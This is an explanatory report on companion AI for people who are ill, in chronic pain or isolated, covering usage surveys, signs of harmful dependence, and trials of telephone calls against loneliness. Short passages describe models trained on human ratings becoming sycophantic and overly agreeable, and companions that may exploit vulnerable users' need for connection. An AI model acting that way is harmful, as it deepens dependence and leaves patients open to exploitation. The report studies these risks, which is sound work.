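# Designing companion AI for people who are ill, in pain or isolated

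## Who uses companion AI while ill, in pain or alone

Companion AI is conversational software that people use for ongoing personal or emotional company, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. It may be an app built around a character, a general assistant such as ChatGPT, or a smart speaker. Some of the people who confide in it are ill, in chronic pain or isolated. How well it serves them depends a good deal on its dispositions, which are its stable tendencies in responding, such as whether it agrees, reassures, asks questions or suggests calling a friend. A disposition that comforts someone on a bad night may also lead to harmful dependence over months.

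### What counts as a companion

Dedicated apps are the most visible kind of companion AI. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) names Replika, Character.AI, Candy.AI and Nomi.AI, whose makers designed them for conversation, role-play and an ongoing relationship. Replika launched in 2017 and had more than 30 million users by August 2024, as Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues report in *Digital Companionship* (2025). Users pick their companion's avatar and name, choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner, and can talk to it by voice call.

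General assistants probably provide more companionship than companion apps do. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 people who spent over three hours a week with either ChatGPT or Replika, and interviewed 30. The uses of the two products overlapped, with some people writing documents with Replika and talking to ChatGPT about their troubles. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a US poll of people who turn to AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Researchers and regulators who look only at products sold as companions will therefore miss much of this use.

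About a third of US adults own a smart speaker such as an Amazon Echo, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Owning one is very different from using it for company, and only 6% of the companion users in the Elon University poll had used Alexa Plus, Amazon's AI voice assistant. Speech still matters a great deal to people who cannot see a screen or whose hands hurt too much to type.

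A companion's disposition comes from several layers of work. The first is a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to produce plausible continuations. Developers train it further on examples of following instructions, and then on people's ratings of its answers, a step known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of 58 sources, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) note that this step can amplify supportive language and deference, and make the model too quick to agree when a situation is ambiguous. The company then adds standing instructions, for example to be brief, to be affectionate or to mention a crisis line. Memory carries details from one conversation into the next, so the software can ask on Tuesday about a scan the user had on Monday. A name, a face and a voice may make the same words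 feel more like someone's presence, though Li and colleagues treat this effect as a hypothesis.

In the Elon University poll, 28% of companion users had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them. Companies can also adjust a chatbot's warmth. Users noticed the loss of warmth when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, and their complaints led the company to bring the model back for a time and to work on making its successor, GPT-5, warmer, as Manoli and colleagues recount.

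### Loneliness, isolation and chronic pain

Loneliness is the feeling of a gap between the relationships a person has and those they want. Social isolation means having few contacts or relationships, whether or not the person minds. Chronic pain is pain that lasts or recurs for more than three months.

Loneliness, isolation and chronic pain can each occur without the other two. A healthy woman with a full calendar can be lonely. Data & Society's *All the Lonely People*, an essay from an interview and diary study of chatbot users, describes the loneliness of being with a partner who is half-absorbed in a phone, and of a workday full of digital messages but no real conversation. A retired man in good health who sees his daughter once a month and likes his own company is isolated but not lonely. A teacher with ten years of arthritis who sings in a choir and comes home to a close family has chronic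 pain but is neither isolated nor lonely. The distinction matters in practice because a chatbot might make an isolated person less lonely, but they would remain just as isolated, since it adds no human contact.

Illness, pain and isolation often occur together. *Conversational Agents to Support Pain Management*, a review of chatbots for pain, lists depression, poor sleep, reduced activity and restricted social participation among the problems that commonly accompany chronic pain. U.S. Pain Foundation's *What It Really Means to Live with Chronic Pain* (2025) cites a federal estimate that 24.3% of American adults have chronic pain. The foundation, a patient group, surveyed 2,420 people in May 2025. Of its respondents, 93% said that pain significantly limits their physical activity, and 87% had lived with it for more than five years. People who answer a patient group's questionnaire are probably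 worse off than most people with pain, so these percentages likely overstate how severe chronic pain usually is. Pain can also isolate people over several years, as those who cannot predict a flare cancel plans, give up the job or sport where they met people, and lose touch with friends.

The heavy users whom Manoli and colleagues studied valued chatbots' constant availability and what the researchers call "inexhaustible tolerance". Participants in the Data & Society study repeatedly said they turned to a chatbot when they were alone, often late at night, and many described relief at not having to worry about being a burden. Among Americans who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 18% said they had been too embarrassed to talk to a person, according to HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information*. These findings come from general users, but each motive seems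 likely to matter more to someone who has described the same symptoms to the same relatives for years.

Companion AI also appeals to some users because it gives them privacy from people who know them. In the Elon University poll, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people, though only 31% had a lot of trust, or complete trust, that the conversations were confidential. Most still preferred human company: 59% would rather talk with friends or family, 11% would rather talk with AI, and 27% valued both about equally. People whose friends are asleep or gone may turn to AI despite that preference.

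### How many patients use one

The best counts cover the general public. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). The shares were 20% and 7% among adults under 30, but 2% and 1% among those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). The age group with the most chronic illness therefore used chatbots least for companionship.

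Elon University counts 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", based on YouGov interviews with 4,268 people in May 2026. That category includes anyone who used AI for their own amusement. Only 20% of the companion users had turned to a chatbot when feeling lonely. That is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4%.

Both polls may still undercount people who use chatbots for company, because not all of them set out to find it. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* describes a survey of 1,131 US users of Character.AI in which fewer than 12% gave companionship as their primary reason, while more than half called the chatbot a friend, companion or romantic partner. Patients can easily start by asking about a symptom and go on to talk about other things. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, found that 32% of US adults had asked a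 chatbot for health information in the past year.

None of those figures separates people who are ill from people who are well. A survey by the American Foundation for the Blind does, though it asked about therapy, not company. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,070 US adults with a disability or health condition, 524 of whom had a chronic health condition, and 665 without. All of them already used AI in some form, and they were surveyed between July and October 2025. The foundation's *Select Uses and Benefits of AI* reports that 8.8% of the first group and 7.2% of the second had tried AI as a therapist in the previous two years, a gap that chance alone could easily produce in samples of this size. The most common reasons across both groups were constant availability (32%), anonymity (21%) and lower cost (17%), much the same as those general users give.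 One participant with physical and mental health disabilities felt less judged by a bot and called the experience "liberating".

In this sample, 84% of participants had a job, so it includes few people who are too ill to work, the group most likely to spend the day alone. The sample also covers only people who already use AI, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of all disabled people use it.

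In interviews for *The Impact of a Health Coaching App on the Subjective Well-Being*, people with several long-term illnesses who had tried a health-coaching app said its chatbot felt like somebody looking out for them. One said it helped with depression and was "like a friend". Another said that contact with health professionals mostly comes when something has gone wrong, whereas the app was there in between. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, reports that patients who had tried chatbots for managing chronic disease found them convenient but worried about the lack of human connection.

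### Comfort or cold substitute

Hunter, Gorely and Beattie (2026), in *Mobile App–Supported Self-Management for Chronic Low Back Pain*, found both reactions in one small group and tried to explain them. They used a realist evaluation, a kind of study used to find out for whom a programme works and in what circumstances, rather than how large its effect is on average. The researchers state a theory in three parts (a context, a mechanism that the programme triggers in that context, and an outcome), put it to participants, and revise it based on their responses.

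Nine people in Scotland, six men and three women aged 35 to 70, used an app called Curable for 12 weeks. All had had low back pain for at least three years. The app teaches people about pain through audio lessons, writing exercises and meditation, and a chatbot named Clara guides them. After the 12 weeks, Hunter, a physiotherapist who specialises in chronic pain, interviewed each participant by telephone.

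The team started with the theory that a human-like chatbot can help people who lack supportive relationships feel less alone. After the interviews, they split this theory in two. A chatbot that makes no social demands can ease shame, guilt and loneliness for people who are socially anxious, fear judgement or find company draining. But people who draw strength from human contact may find the same chatbot fake and cold. One participant said that meeting someone after long isolation can be "quite intimidating", and thought something not quite real might be easier. Another missed seeing how a face reacts and called Clara "robotic".

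Hunter and colleagues list five participants as sources for the first theory, and three of those five are also the only sources for the second. A person can evidently find an undemanding listener useful and still find it cold. The interview method may have encouraged this overlap, because people asked to respond to a theory will talk about what might help someone as well as what helped them. With nine participants, most of them volunteers, the study cannot show how common either reaction is. Clara was also designed mainly to guide users through lessons, and participants thought that better programming could make such a chatbot more supportive.

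Still, how much someone gains seems to depend on whether human contact has become a strain, so the split theory improves on the guess that people with the fewest friends will gain the most. The interviews also show that a companion that is always available can still be too hard to use. During a severe flare, some participants could not face choosing an exercise or even unlocking the app. They wanted it to respond to speech, or to start something that had helped before. Most did not think the app was enough on its own after discharge from the health service and wanted a person to check on them.

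### How to read the trials

Interviews can suggest why a companion helps someone, but finding out whether and how much it helps requires a comparison. Suppose 200 lonely patients fill in a questionnaire on which higher scores mean more loneliness. Their average score is 50, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, is 10.

In a before-and-after study, all 200 people use a companion for a month, and their average score falls from 50 to 44. The companion may have caused little of this drop, because people tend to join a study when they feel worst and then drift back towards their usual state. Flares also subside, and some participants give the answer they think the researchers want.

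A randomised trial deals with much of this by randomly assigning half the patients to the companion and half to a waiting list. After a month the companion group averages 44 and the waiting group 47. Both groups presumably dropped three points with time alone, so the companion accounts for a further three-point drop.

The standardised mean difference (SMD) divides that gap by the spread of scores, which here gives 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. The result does not depend on the questionnaire's units, so readers can compare it with results from other scales. As a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. An SMD of 0.3 means that the average companion user ends the month less lonely than about 62% of the waiting group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Many papers would report this as −0.3 because loneliness went down. A larger SMD does not always mean that people changed more, since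 the same three-point gap would give an SMD of 0.5 in a group whose scores had a spread of only 6.

With 100 people in each group, chance leaves a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) of about 0.2 to 5.8 points, or from almost nothing to nearly double the estimate. The choice of comparison matters as much, because a chatbot that does better than a waiting list may not do better than a weekly phone call from a volunteer. Li and colleagues also advise caution with short studies, small or convenience samples, and outcomes based only on self-report, all of which are common in research on companion AI. Random assignment makes the two groups in a trial comparable, but if both consist of healthy students, the result may not hold for someone housebound with pain.

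## The difference between helpful reliance and harmful dependence

A lower score on a loneliness questionnaire does not show that a companion AI has been good for someone. A man may feel less lonely in March because he talks to one every evening, but by June he may have stopped returning his brother's calls. Judging his case requires distinguishing helpful reliance from harmful dependence, and researchers do not yet agree on where to draw the line.

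### Reliance, attachment, dependence and problematic use

Reliance is the broadest term. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional reliance as the extent to which people turn to an AI for emotional support and help managing their feelings, and does not treat it as a problem in itself. Attachment is an emotional bond in which the user feels close to the companion and wants to keep it. Emotional dependence means needing the companion to manage one's feelings and being distressed when it is unavailable. Problematic use is use that a person struggles to control and that causes trouble elsewhere in their life.

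A person can have one of these without the others. A woman who asks a chatbot to talk her through every hospital scan relies on it but may feel no bond with it. A widower may be fond of the character he jokes with after supper but not be upset when the service is down. Doctors who treat pain make a similar distinction. A patient who takes an opioid as prescribed for a year will probably have withdrawal symptoms on stopping. Doctors call this physical dependence, and use "addiction" to mean compulsive use despite harm.

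*Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) measured problematic use with an adapted version of the Generalized Problematic Internet Use Scale 2. In the original questionnaire, people rate how much they agree that they find it hard to control their time online, would feel lost if they could not go online, and have missed social engagements because of their internet use.

Nguyen and colleagues look for emotional dependence in what people type. To guide the coders who read their transcripts, they wrote example sentences in which a user credits the companion with calming them down, trusts it to tell them how to feel, or fears that an update will take away the version they know. These sentences illustrate a coding scheme and are not a tested questionnaire. Questionnaires do exist, and Andree Hartanto, a psychologist at Singapore Management University (SMU), argues for keeping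 them separate. He told SMU (2026) that without good measures, researchers cannot know whether they are studying attachment, dependency, liking, trust or general use of technology. His group has published an AI Attachment Scale, which it validated with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States, and a Generative AI Dependency Scale.

Dependence scales that researchers developed with healthy people may give misleading results for patients. A housebound man may well agree that he would feel lost offline, because he orders his groceries and prescriptions and talks to his friends online. He may also have missed a dozen social engagements because of pain.

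### Five marks of harm

Five signs can help show that reliance has become harmful: the companion takes the place of people, the user is distressed when it is absent, they can no longer cope alone, they neglect their care, and they are open to exploitation.

Displacement means that time or confidences go to the companion that would otherwise have gone to other people. It is hard to detect because one has to know what the user would have done without the companion, which an experiment can estimate. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some described asking other people for help they would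 normally have sought from the AI. Since 84% of participants used AI mostly for productivity, a chatbot can apparently displace human contact even when its users don't treat it as a friend. But these were general users, most of whom presumably had people around to ask.

Distress when the companion is absent is easier to see, but its meaning is less clear. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) cites documented withdrawal-like symptoms among users whose companion service shut down. Some distress shows only that a person valued what they lost. Distress is more worrying if it lasts, or if the person can no longer sleep or take comfort from anyone else.

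The only way to tell whether someone has lost the ability to cope alone is to compare them with their own past. Someone who used to get through a bad evening with a heat pack and an audiobook, but now cannot settle until the companion has talked them down, has lost some of that ability. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that one cause may be that relationships with companions have no natural endpoint. When a course of physiotherapy finishes or a visitor goes home, the patient finds out what they can manage alone, but a companion never has to leave. The paper presents its account of how this might reduce a user's autonomy as a hypothesis.

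Neglected care includes skipping exercises, missing appointments, and telling the companion about new symptoms but never telling a nurse. It matters more for patients than for other users, and a general questionnaire about chatbot use may overlook it. It can also be a misleading sign of dependence, because people miss appointments when they are too ill to go.

Openness to exploitation means that someone else could profit from the user's need. It is a risk more than an injury, since years can pass without anyone taking advantage. Uğuz (2026), in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, argues that companies earn more when users engage for longer, so grieving, isolated or unwell people make ideal customers because they attach more strongly and disclose more. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, likewise describe an industry that exploits loneliness and sells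 intimacy. Companies can do this without intending to. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, separate conversations, although people use them for months. Such training may teach a model to exploit people's susceptibility to social connection.

### Three hard cases

A woman whose illness keeps her in bed, and who has no visitors, might talk to a companion for five hours a day. That is more than three times the 93 minutes a day that Character.AI users averaged in 2024, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection*. If nobody would have visited her anyway, the companion displaces nobody. She would be distressed to lose it, but she would also be distressed if her radio broke and she could not get another. Her hours of use don't show whether the companion harms her care, which depends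 on things like whether she still tells the district nurse about a sore on her heel. Of the marks of harmful dependence, only openness to exploitation clearly applies to her, because she would have little power to refuse if the company doubled its price or began recommending supplements.

Using a companion for only a few hours a month does not rule out harm. A man might open one only during pain flares, at 3 a.m., for perhaps 20 minutes on four nights a month, because his wife is asleep and he does not want to wake her. In most respects this is a sensible use of something available at any hour. But if he used to tell her about the bad nights over breakfast and has stopped because he has already told the companion, it has replaced those conversations. He may also have given up breathing exercises that once worked. And if the pain on one of those nights is of a new kind, 20 minutes of comfort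 could delay a necessary call for medical help.

A wheelchair user may spend 14 hours a day in the chair, be unable to get around without it and panic if it breaks. This reliance is helpful because the chair gives them an ability they would otherwise lack and takes them to work and to their friends. Distress and inability to manage alone are therefore not enough to show that dependence on an AI companion is harmful. Distress is a sign of harm when it is out of proportion to what the person has lost, and inability to cope is a sign of harm when the companion has eroded an ability that the person had or could have built.

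The comparison with a wheelchair only partly excuses companions. Someone who can walk a little may lose strength by using a chair for every journey, which is one reason physiotherapists ask about it. A chair also doesn't affect whether its user wants to see people, whereas a companion talks to its user about their relationships and may change what they want from those relationships. A companion is more like a wheelchair the more it helps its user return to other people and to care.

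### What hours of use reveal

Liu and colleagues studied whether heavier users are lonelier. Through an online research panel, they recruited 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Participants reported how often they used the chatbot and how long their sessions lasted, and completed short questionnaires on loneliness, social networks, personality and problematic use.

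Longer sessions were associated with slightly more loneliness (a correlation of 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other factors. Frequency of use had no reliable relationship with loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood) and a small social network predicted loneliness much better, and problematic use predicted it to a lesser degree. Session length and frequency were moderately correlated with problematic use, at 0.30 and 0.34. In a randomised trial of 981 ChatGPT users, people who chose to spend more time on the chatbot reported more emotional dependence. Long hours of use may therefore be a reason to ask further questions, but they are not enough to establish that someone's reliance is harmful.

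The researchers then sorted people into seven groups by how similar their answers were, using a computer method called K-means clustering.

| Group | Share of sample | Chatbot use | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged light users | 8% | Low | Average | Intermediate |
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23% | Average | Low | Intermediate |
| AI-wary light users | 12% | Average to low | Low | Lowest |
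| Lonely moderate users | 14% | Average | High | High |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18% | High | Below average | High |
| Lonely light users | 15% | Average | High | Intermediate |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 11% | Average, in short sessions | High | Intermediate |

The fulfilled dependent users scored about as high on problematic use as the lonely moderate users and spent longer in each session, yet they were less lonely than average and reported that the chatbot had improved their dealings with people. Dependence may do them no harm, or they may have had enough friends to begin with and the harm has yet to show. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish these explanations, nor can it show whether lonely people turned to chatbots or became lonely by using them.

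The groups are not clearly separated. Their silhouette score was −0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher scores mean that people are closer to their own group than to others. The average participant was therefore no closer to their own group than to a neighbouring one. The seven types are better read as rough descriptions of how these traits combine than as distinct kinds of people. The differences in loneliness between the groups also prove little, because the researchers used loneliness as one of the traits that defined them.

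Most participants were American, and 62% worked full time. Liu and colleagues did not ask whether they were receiving mental health treatment. Only about five people (1.3%) reported sessions of more than four hours, so we can learn almost nothing from the survey about the woman who talks to a companion from her bed for five hours a day.

### Signs of overreliance in real conversations

Questionnaires depend on what people notice and admit about themselves. Nguyen and colleagues worked from conversations instead, and in November 2026 they published a taxonomy of relational risks. One list covers 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive or that reduces a person's autonomy. The other covers 35 harms that arise from the relationship with the AI, such as distress, dependency or withdrawal from other people. The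 researchers drew the behaviours from 44 earlier papers and the harms from 69. They kept the lists separate to check whether the behaviours and harms occur together.

They applied the taxonomy to 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after excluding histories that were purely fictional role-play. Three to five coders read each history turn by turn and kept only the labels that a majority accepted. A harm counted only if it was linked to the AI, so a user merely mentioning grief about a divorce did not count. Agreement between coders was fairly good, with a median of 0.76 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

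At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 63% of the histories, but only about 10% of users' messages. Five histories contained 61% of those messages. Relational harms appeared in 12 histories, or 10.5%. One user felt guilty about not making enough time for her companion. Another said that talking to it had made her notice how lonely she was.

The 63% figure does not mean that most of these users were overreliant, because almost anyone who uses a companion as intended will show the two most common behaviours. These were treating the AI as a genuine companion and sharing details of one's private life, and together they made up 62% of all instances. Sharing private details includes talking about one's health, so a patient who mentions a bad night would count. Nguyen and colleagues caution that no single behaviour establishes harm, and they advise looking for recurring combinations, such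 as dependence together with exclusivity and distress.

The link between behaviours and harms is also partly circular, because "emotional dependence" is on the list of behaviours and "dependency" is on the list of harms. Of the 25 times emotional dependence occurred alongside a harm, the harm was dependency in 11. Many of the histories were too short to show dependence developing. Among the 63 participants whose records had usable dates, the median history covered about two and a half hours.

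The team also tested whether openly available language models could spot the behaviours. For 12 of the 14, at least one set-up did so satisfactorily, though one message in five in the test sets was a true example, a far higher rate than in ordinary use. Every model missed the other two, which were saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people and returning compulsively after trying to stop. These are among the clearest signs of displacement and lost control, but the first occurred only five times and the second only once. People seldom tell a companion that they have dropped their friends. A company that relied on such a detector would mostly find affection and disclosure, and it would have to monitor very intimate conversations.

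Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding lightly to repeated warning signs, for example by asking users for their own view before offering advice. They want stronger evidence before any more intrusive step, because interrupting a supportive relationship can do harm. This caution seems especially appropriate for patients with few other sources of support.

### The argument that the alternative is nobody

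Many people would accept that a companion is inferior to a friend and still want the bedbound woman to have one. Their reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. She has nobody else to talk to.
2. Nobody else would come if she had no companion.
3. A companion gives her some of what she lacks.
4. Whatever harm it does is smaller than that benefit.
5. So it is right to offer her one.

The first premise is true of some people and only feels true to others. One user in Nguyen and colleagues' study said she was sad to be venting to an AI because it felt as if she had no one else, though she had a boyfriend. Another had good friends but could not see how talking to them would help. People who lack one kind of help may also still have another. Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, cites figures showing that 16,522 people had waited more than 18 months for mental health treatment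 from Britain's National Health Service. No therapist is available to them for now, but a friend, a patient group or a telephone volunteer may be.

The second premise, that the absence of other people is fixed, may be false, because a companion may help to keep them away. The participants who gave up AI assistants for two weeks saw more of other people. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that combined two years of Reddit posts with interviews and found that seeking emotional support from a companion can draw users away from important relationships. Neither study concerned people who cannot leave their beds. In the bedbound woman's case, other people might be the ones who withdraw. A nephew may ring less often once he knows that she has something to talk to, and a hard-pressed charity may give her volunteer's slot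 to someone else. This is conjecture, but if it happened, the premise would be false and nobody would notice, because everyone would still believe that she had no alternative.

The third premise has at least some testimony to support it. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) recounts a survey of 1,006 student users of Replika in which 30 said, without prompting, that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. A loneliness researcher writing in Fortune (2026) objects that a fulfilling social life includes what we do for others as well as what we receive. A chatbot has no needs for its user to meet. This objection may matter a great deal to patients, who often spend years receiving help and have few chances to give any. Still, the premise requires only that a companion supply part of what is missing, and being listened to is part of it.

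The fourth premise has drawn the most direct reply. In "How AI companions could deepen social inequality", published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026, Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argue that the people with the least human support bear the most risk. According to SmarterArticles, they describe a rich-get-richer process in which people with strong ties use a companion as a supplement, for instance to rehearse a difficult conversation before having it with a friend, while isolated people use it as a substitute. The isolated users then get less practice with other people and gradually lose social skills, which leaves them more isolated. The authors borrow a model from safety science in which harm occurs when weaknesses in several layers of protection line up, and they regard weak governance as the most pressing gap.

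In 2002, the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues found a similar pattern in internet use, which predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reported lower well-being among users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions. But unhappy people may seek more support in the first place. Zhang and her co-authors base their framework on existing studies and do not claim to have established cause and effect.

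Even if they are right about who bears the most risk, the fourth premise may still hold. If a companion raises a connected person's well-being by two points and an isolated person's by one, the gap between them widens, but the isolated person is still better off than without it. If it instead lowers the isolated person's well-being by one point, the gap also widens, but the argument fails. The bedbound woman's case depends on how isolated people fare with a companion compared with similar people who have none, which a comparison between isolated and connected users cannot show. AIBM's *Synthetic companions, real risks*, which concerns boys and young men, holds that the benefits and the risks are concentrated in the same vulnerable people. If the same is true of patients, a high risk alone is no reason to withhold a companion from them.

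Losing social skills can also harm some patients more than others. It matters much more to a man of 30 who will probably recover from surgery and go back to work than to a woman of 85 who is dying and has outlived her friends.

If all four premises hold, they support offering an AI companion while someone keeps looking for human company. They do not excuse bad design. A person with no alternative is likely to tolerate a poor product, so the strongest argument for giving her a companion is also a reason to hold its maker to a higher standard.

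### Whether clinicians should ask

For patients who see few other people, a doctor or nurse may be the one to notice that reliance on a chatbot has become harmful. Susan Shelmerdine and Matthew Nour proposed in the Christmas 2025 issue of *The BMJ* that clinicians treat problematic chatbot use as a new environmental risk factor when they assess someone with a disturbed mental state. According to BMJ Group's summary, clinicians would start with a gentle enquiry, particularly during holiday periods, and if necessary ask more directed questions about compulsive use, dependency and emotional attachment.

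The article is an opinion piece and acknowledges that much remains unknown. It calls for studies of how common the risks are, how to train clinicians to assess patients' use of AI, and which treatments work for problematic dependency. It raises particular concern about younger people, and its proposal covers patients with a disturbed mental state, not everyone who attends a pain clinic.

Screening more widely could flag more people without a harmful dependence than with one. If 50 of a clinic's 1,000 patients had a harmful dependence on a companion, a short questionnaire might identify 40 of them but also wrongly flag one in ten of the rest. The clinic would then have 135 patients to follow up, 95 of whom had no such problem. Some of those 95 might feel ashamed of something that had been helping them, and people who chose a chatbot because it did not judge them may hide it from the next doctor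 who asks.

Asking about hours of use would be a poor way to screen for dependence, given the weak correlations that Liu and colleagues found. A clinician could instead ask what the patient did on bad nights before they had the companion, who else knows about those nights, and whether the patient has told the companion about any symptoms they haven't mentioned to the clinic. The last question could be useful even if the patient isn't dependent, because the answer may reveal a symptom that needs treatment.

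## What relieves loneliness in people who are ill or housebound

Psychologists and charities were trying to relieve loneliness decades before companion chatbots existed. Several of the larger trials tested telephone calls to older people with long-term illnesses, many of whom lived alone or rarely went out. The callers were human, but the results help show what companion AI should try to do for someone who is ill and alone.

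### Four kinds of help

*A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness* (Masi, Chen and colleagues, 2011) sorts loneliness programmes by what they try to change. Some create more chances to meet people. One programme offered blood pressure checks in the lobbies of single-room hotels, whose older residents mostly stayed in their rooms because of disability and fear of crime. Over time the residents got talking and found shared interests. Others provide social support, for instance to bereaved people or to older people who have moved away from their friends. Others teach social skills, such as holding a conversation, using the telephone and coping with silences. The rest try to change how lonely people expect others to treat them. If a woman is sure that her neighbours find her a nuisance, a therapist might ask what she has actually seen them do.

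For someone who is housebound, more contact treats isolation more directly than loneliness. Bennett (2026), in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, describes a UK study of about 4,500 people who were isolated or lonely, only about 9% of whom were both. The overlap is presumably larger among people who cannot go out. Even so, according to Masi and colleagues, the quality of people's relationships predicts loneliness better than the number does.

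### How loneliness leads to suspicion and withdrawal

Programmes try to change what lonely people expect from others because loneliness tends to make people wary of the company they want. Masi and colleagues describe loneliness as a signal, like hunger or thirst, that normally pushes people to repair a broken connection, but it also makes them watch for rejection. A lonely man might read a friend's short reply as coldness and answer curtly or stop answering. If the friend then backs off, the man takes this as proof that the friend is tired of him.

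Masi and colleagues cite several studies that support parts of this account. In one experiment, researchers used hypnosis to make people feel more or less lonely. When people felt lonelier, they also felt shyer, angrier and more anxious, and thought less of their social skills and the support around them. In a diary study, 134 undergraduates reported their mood and company at nine random moments a day for a week. Bad interactions predicted low mood later, low mood predicted worse interactions, and the effect of a bad interaction lasted longer than that of a good one. In an analysis of more than 6,000 people in the Framingham Heart Study, lonely people moved toward the edges of their social networks over the years.

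Lonely people are sometimes right to be wary. *Loneliness, Social Isolation and Their Difference* suggests that close attention to social cues can help a lonely person choose how to reconnect, but that this attention leads to a vicious circle when the person is too quick to see rejection and the people around them do not help. The second condition matters a great deal in illness, because friends sometimes do get tired of hearing about pain. Experiments on students and hypnotised volunteers cannot show how often a sick person's suspicions are correct, and it would be insulting to treat a correct suspicion as distorted thinking.

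### Whether changing expectations works best

The claim that changing how lonely people think about others works best usually rests on a meta-analysis by Masi and colleagues, which pooled the results of many studies. Studies without a randomised comparison gave larger effects, as expected. Among the randomised trials, programmes that addressed unhelpful thinking about other people did best. *Interventions targeting social isolation in older people*, a separate review, objects that Masi and colleagues searched only two databases with six keywords, and that they combined schoolchildren, homeless youths and older people in programmes ranging from online chat rooms to exercise. The ranking could therefore owe as much to who took part as to the programmes themselves.

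*Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (Lasgaard and colleagues, *American Psychologist*, 2025) pools 280 studies. Of these, 122 were randomised trials with results from the first four weeks after a programme ended. In those trials, the standardised mean difference (SMD) in loneliness was −0.50 (95% confidence interval −0.60 to −0.39). Effects were about as large one to six months after the programmes ended.

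Psychological programmes again ranked first, with a moderate effect, so the newer review broadly supports the earlier ranking. Skills training, social support and work on people's social networks also had small to moderate effects, so the review does not support the stronger claim that nothing else works. "Psychological" is also a broader category than "changing expectations of other people", since it can include treatments that mainly change what people do. Lasgaard and colleagues rated the certainty of their estimates as low or very low and could not say whom the programmes help most.

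The effects for older people who receive help remotely look larger but are less reliable. *The effectiveness of remote delivered intervention for loneliness reduction in older adults* reports an SMD of −1.04 for programmes that address thinking, based on three studies, with a confidence interval from −1.98 (a very large benefit) to −0.10 (a negligible one). Social support had an SMD of −0.47, also from three studies. Six studies of increased contact gave an SMD of only −0.13, with an interval from −0.55 to 0.29. More contact may do little by itself, although these studies don't rule out a moderate benefit.

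### Three trials of telephone calls

Two of the trials closest to these users tested behavioural activation, a therapy that schedules rewarding or meaningful activities to break a cycle of withdrawal and low mood. One was the BASIL+ trial in England and Wales, reported by Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) in *Behavioural activation to mitigate the psychological impacts of COVID-19 restrictions*. The other was the HEAL-HOA trial in Hong Kong. *Layperson-Delivered Telephone-Based Behavioral Activation* (Kwok, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives its results up to three months, and *Behavioral Activation and Mindfulness Interventions in Reducing Loneliness and Improving Well-Being* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the 12-month results. In Texas, Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues (2021) tested calls that included no therapy, in *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of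 Telephone Calls on Loneliness*.

| Trial | Participants | Calls | Comparison | Difference in loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIL+ (Gilbody and colleagues) | 435 people aged 65 or over with low mood and at least two long-term conditions | Up to 8 weekly calls; on average 5 calls of 36 minutes | Usual care and written advice | At 3 months, 0.42 points lower on a scale of 0 to 11, which could be chance |
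| Texas (Kahlon and colleagues) | 240 Meals on Wheels clients, average age 69, all with a chronic disease | Five in the first week, then 2 to 5 a week for 3 weeks; about 10 minutes each | No calls | At 4 weeks, 1.1 points lower on a scale of 3 to 9 |
| HEAL-HOA (Kwok and colleagues; Tang and colleagues) | 1,151 lonely people aged 65 or over, poor and living alone | 8 calls of 30 minutes over 4 weeks | Friendly calls of the same number and length | On a scale of 20 to 80, 2.0 points lower at 3 months and 0.7 at 12 months |

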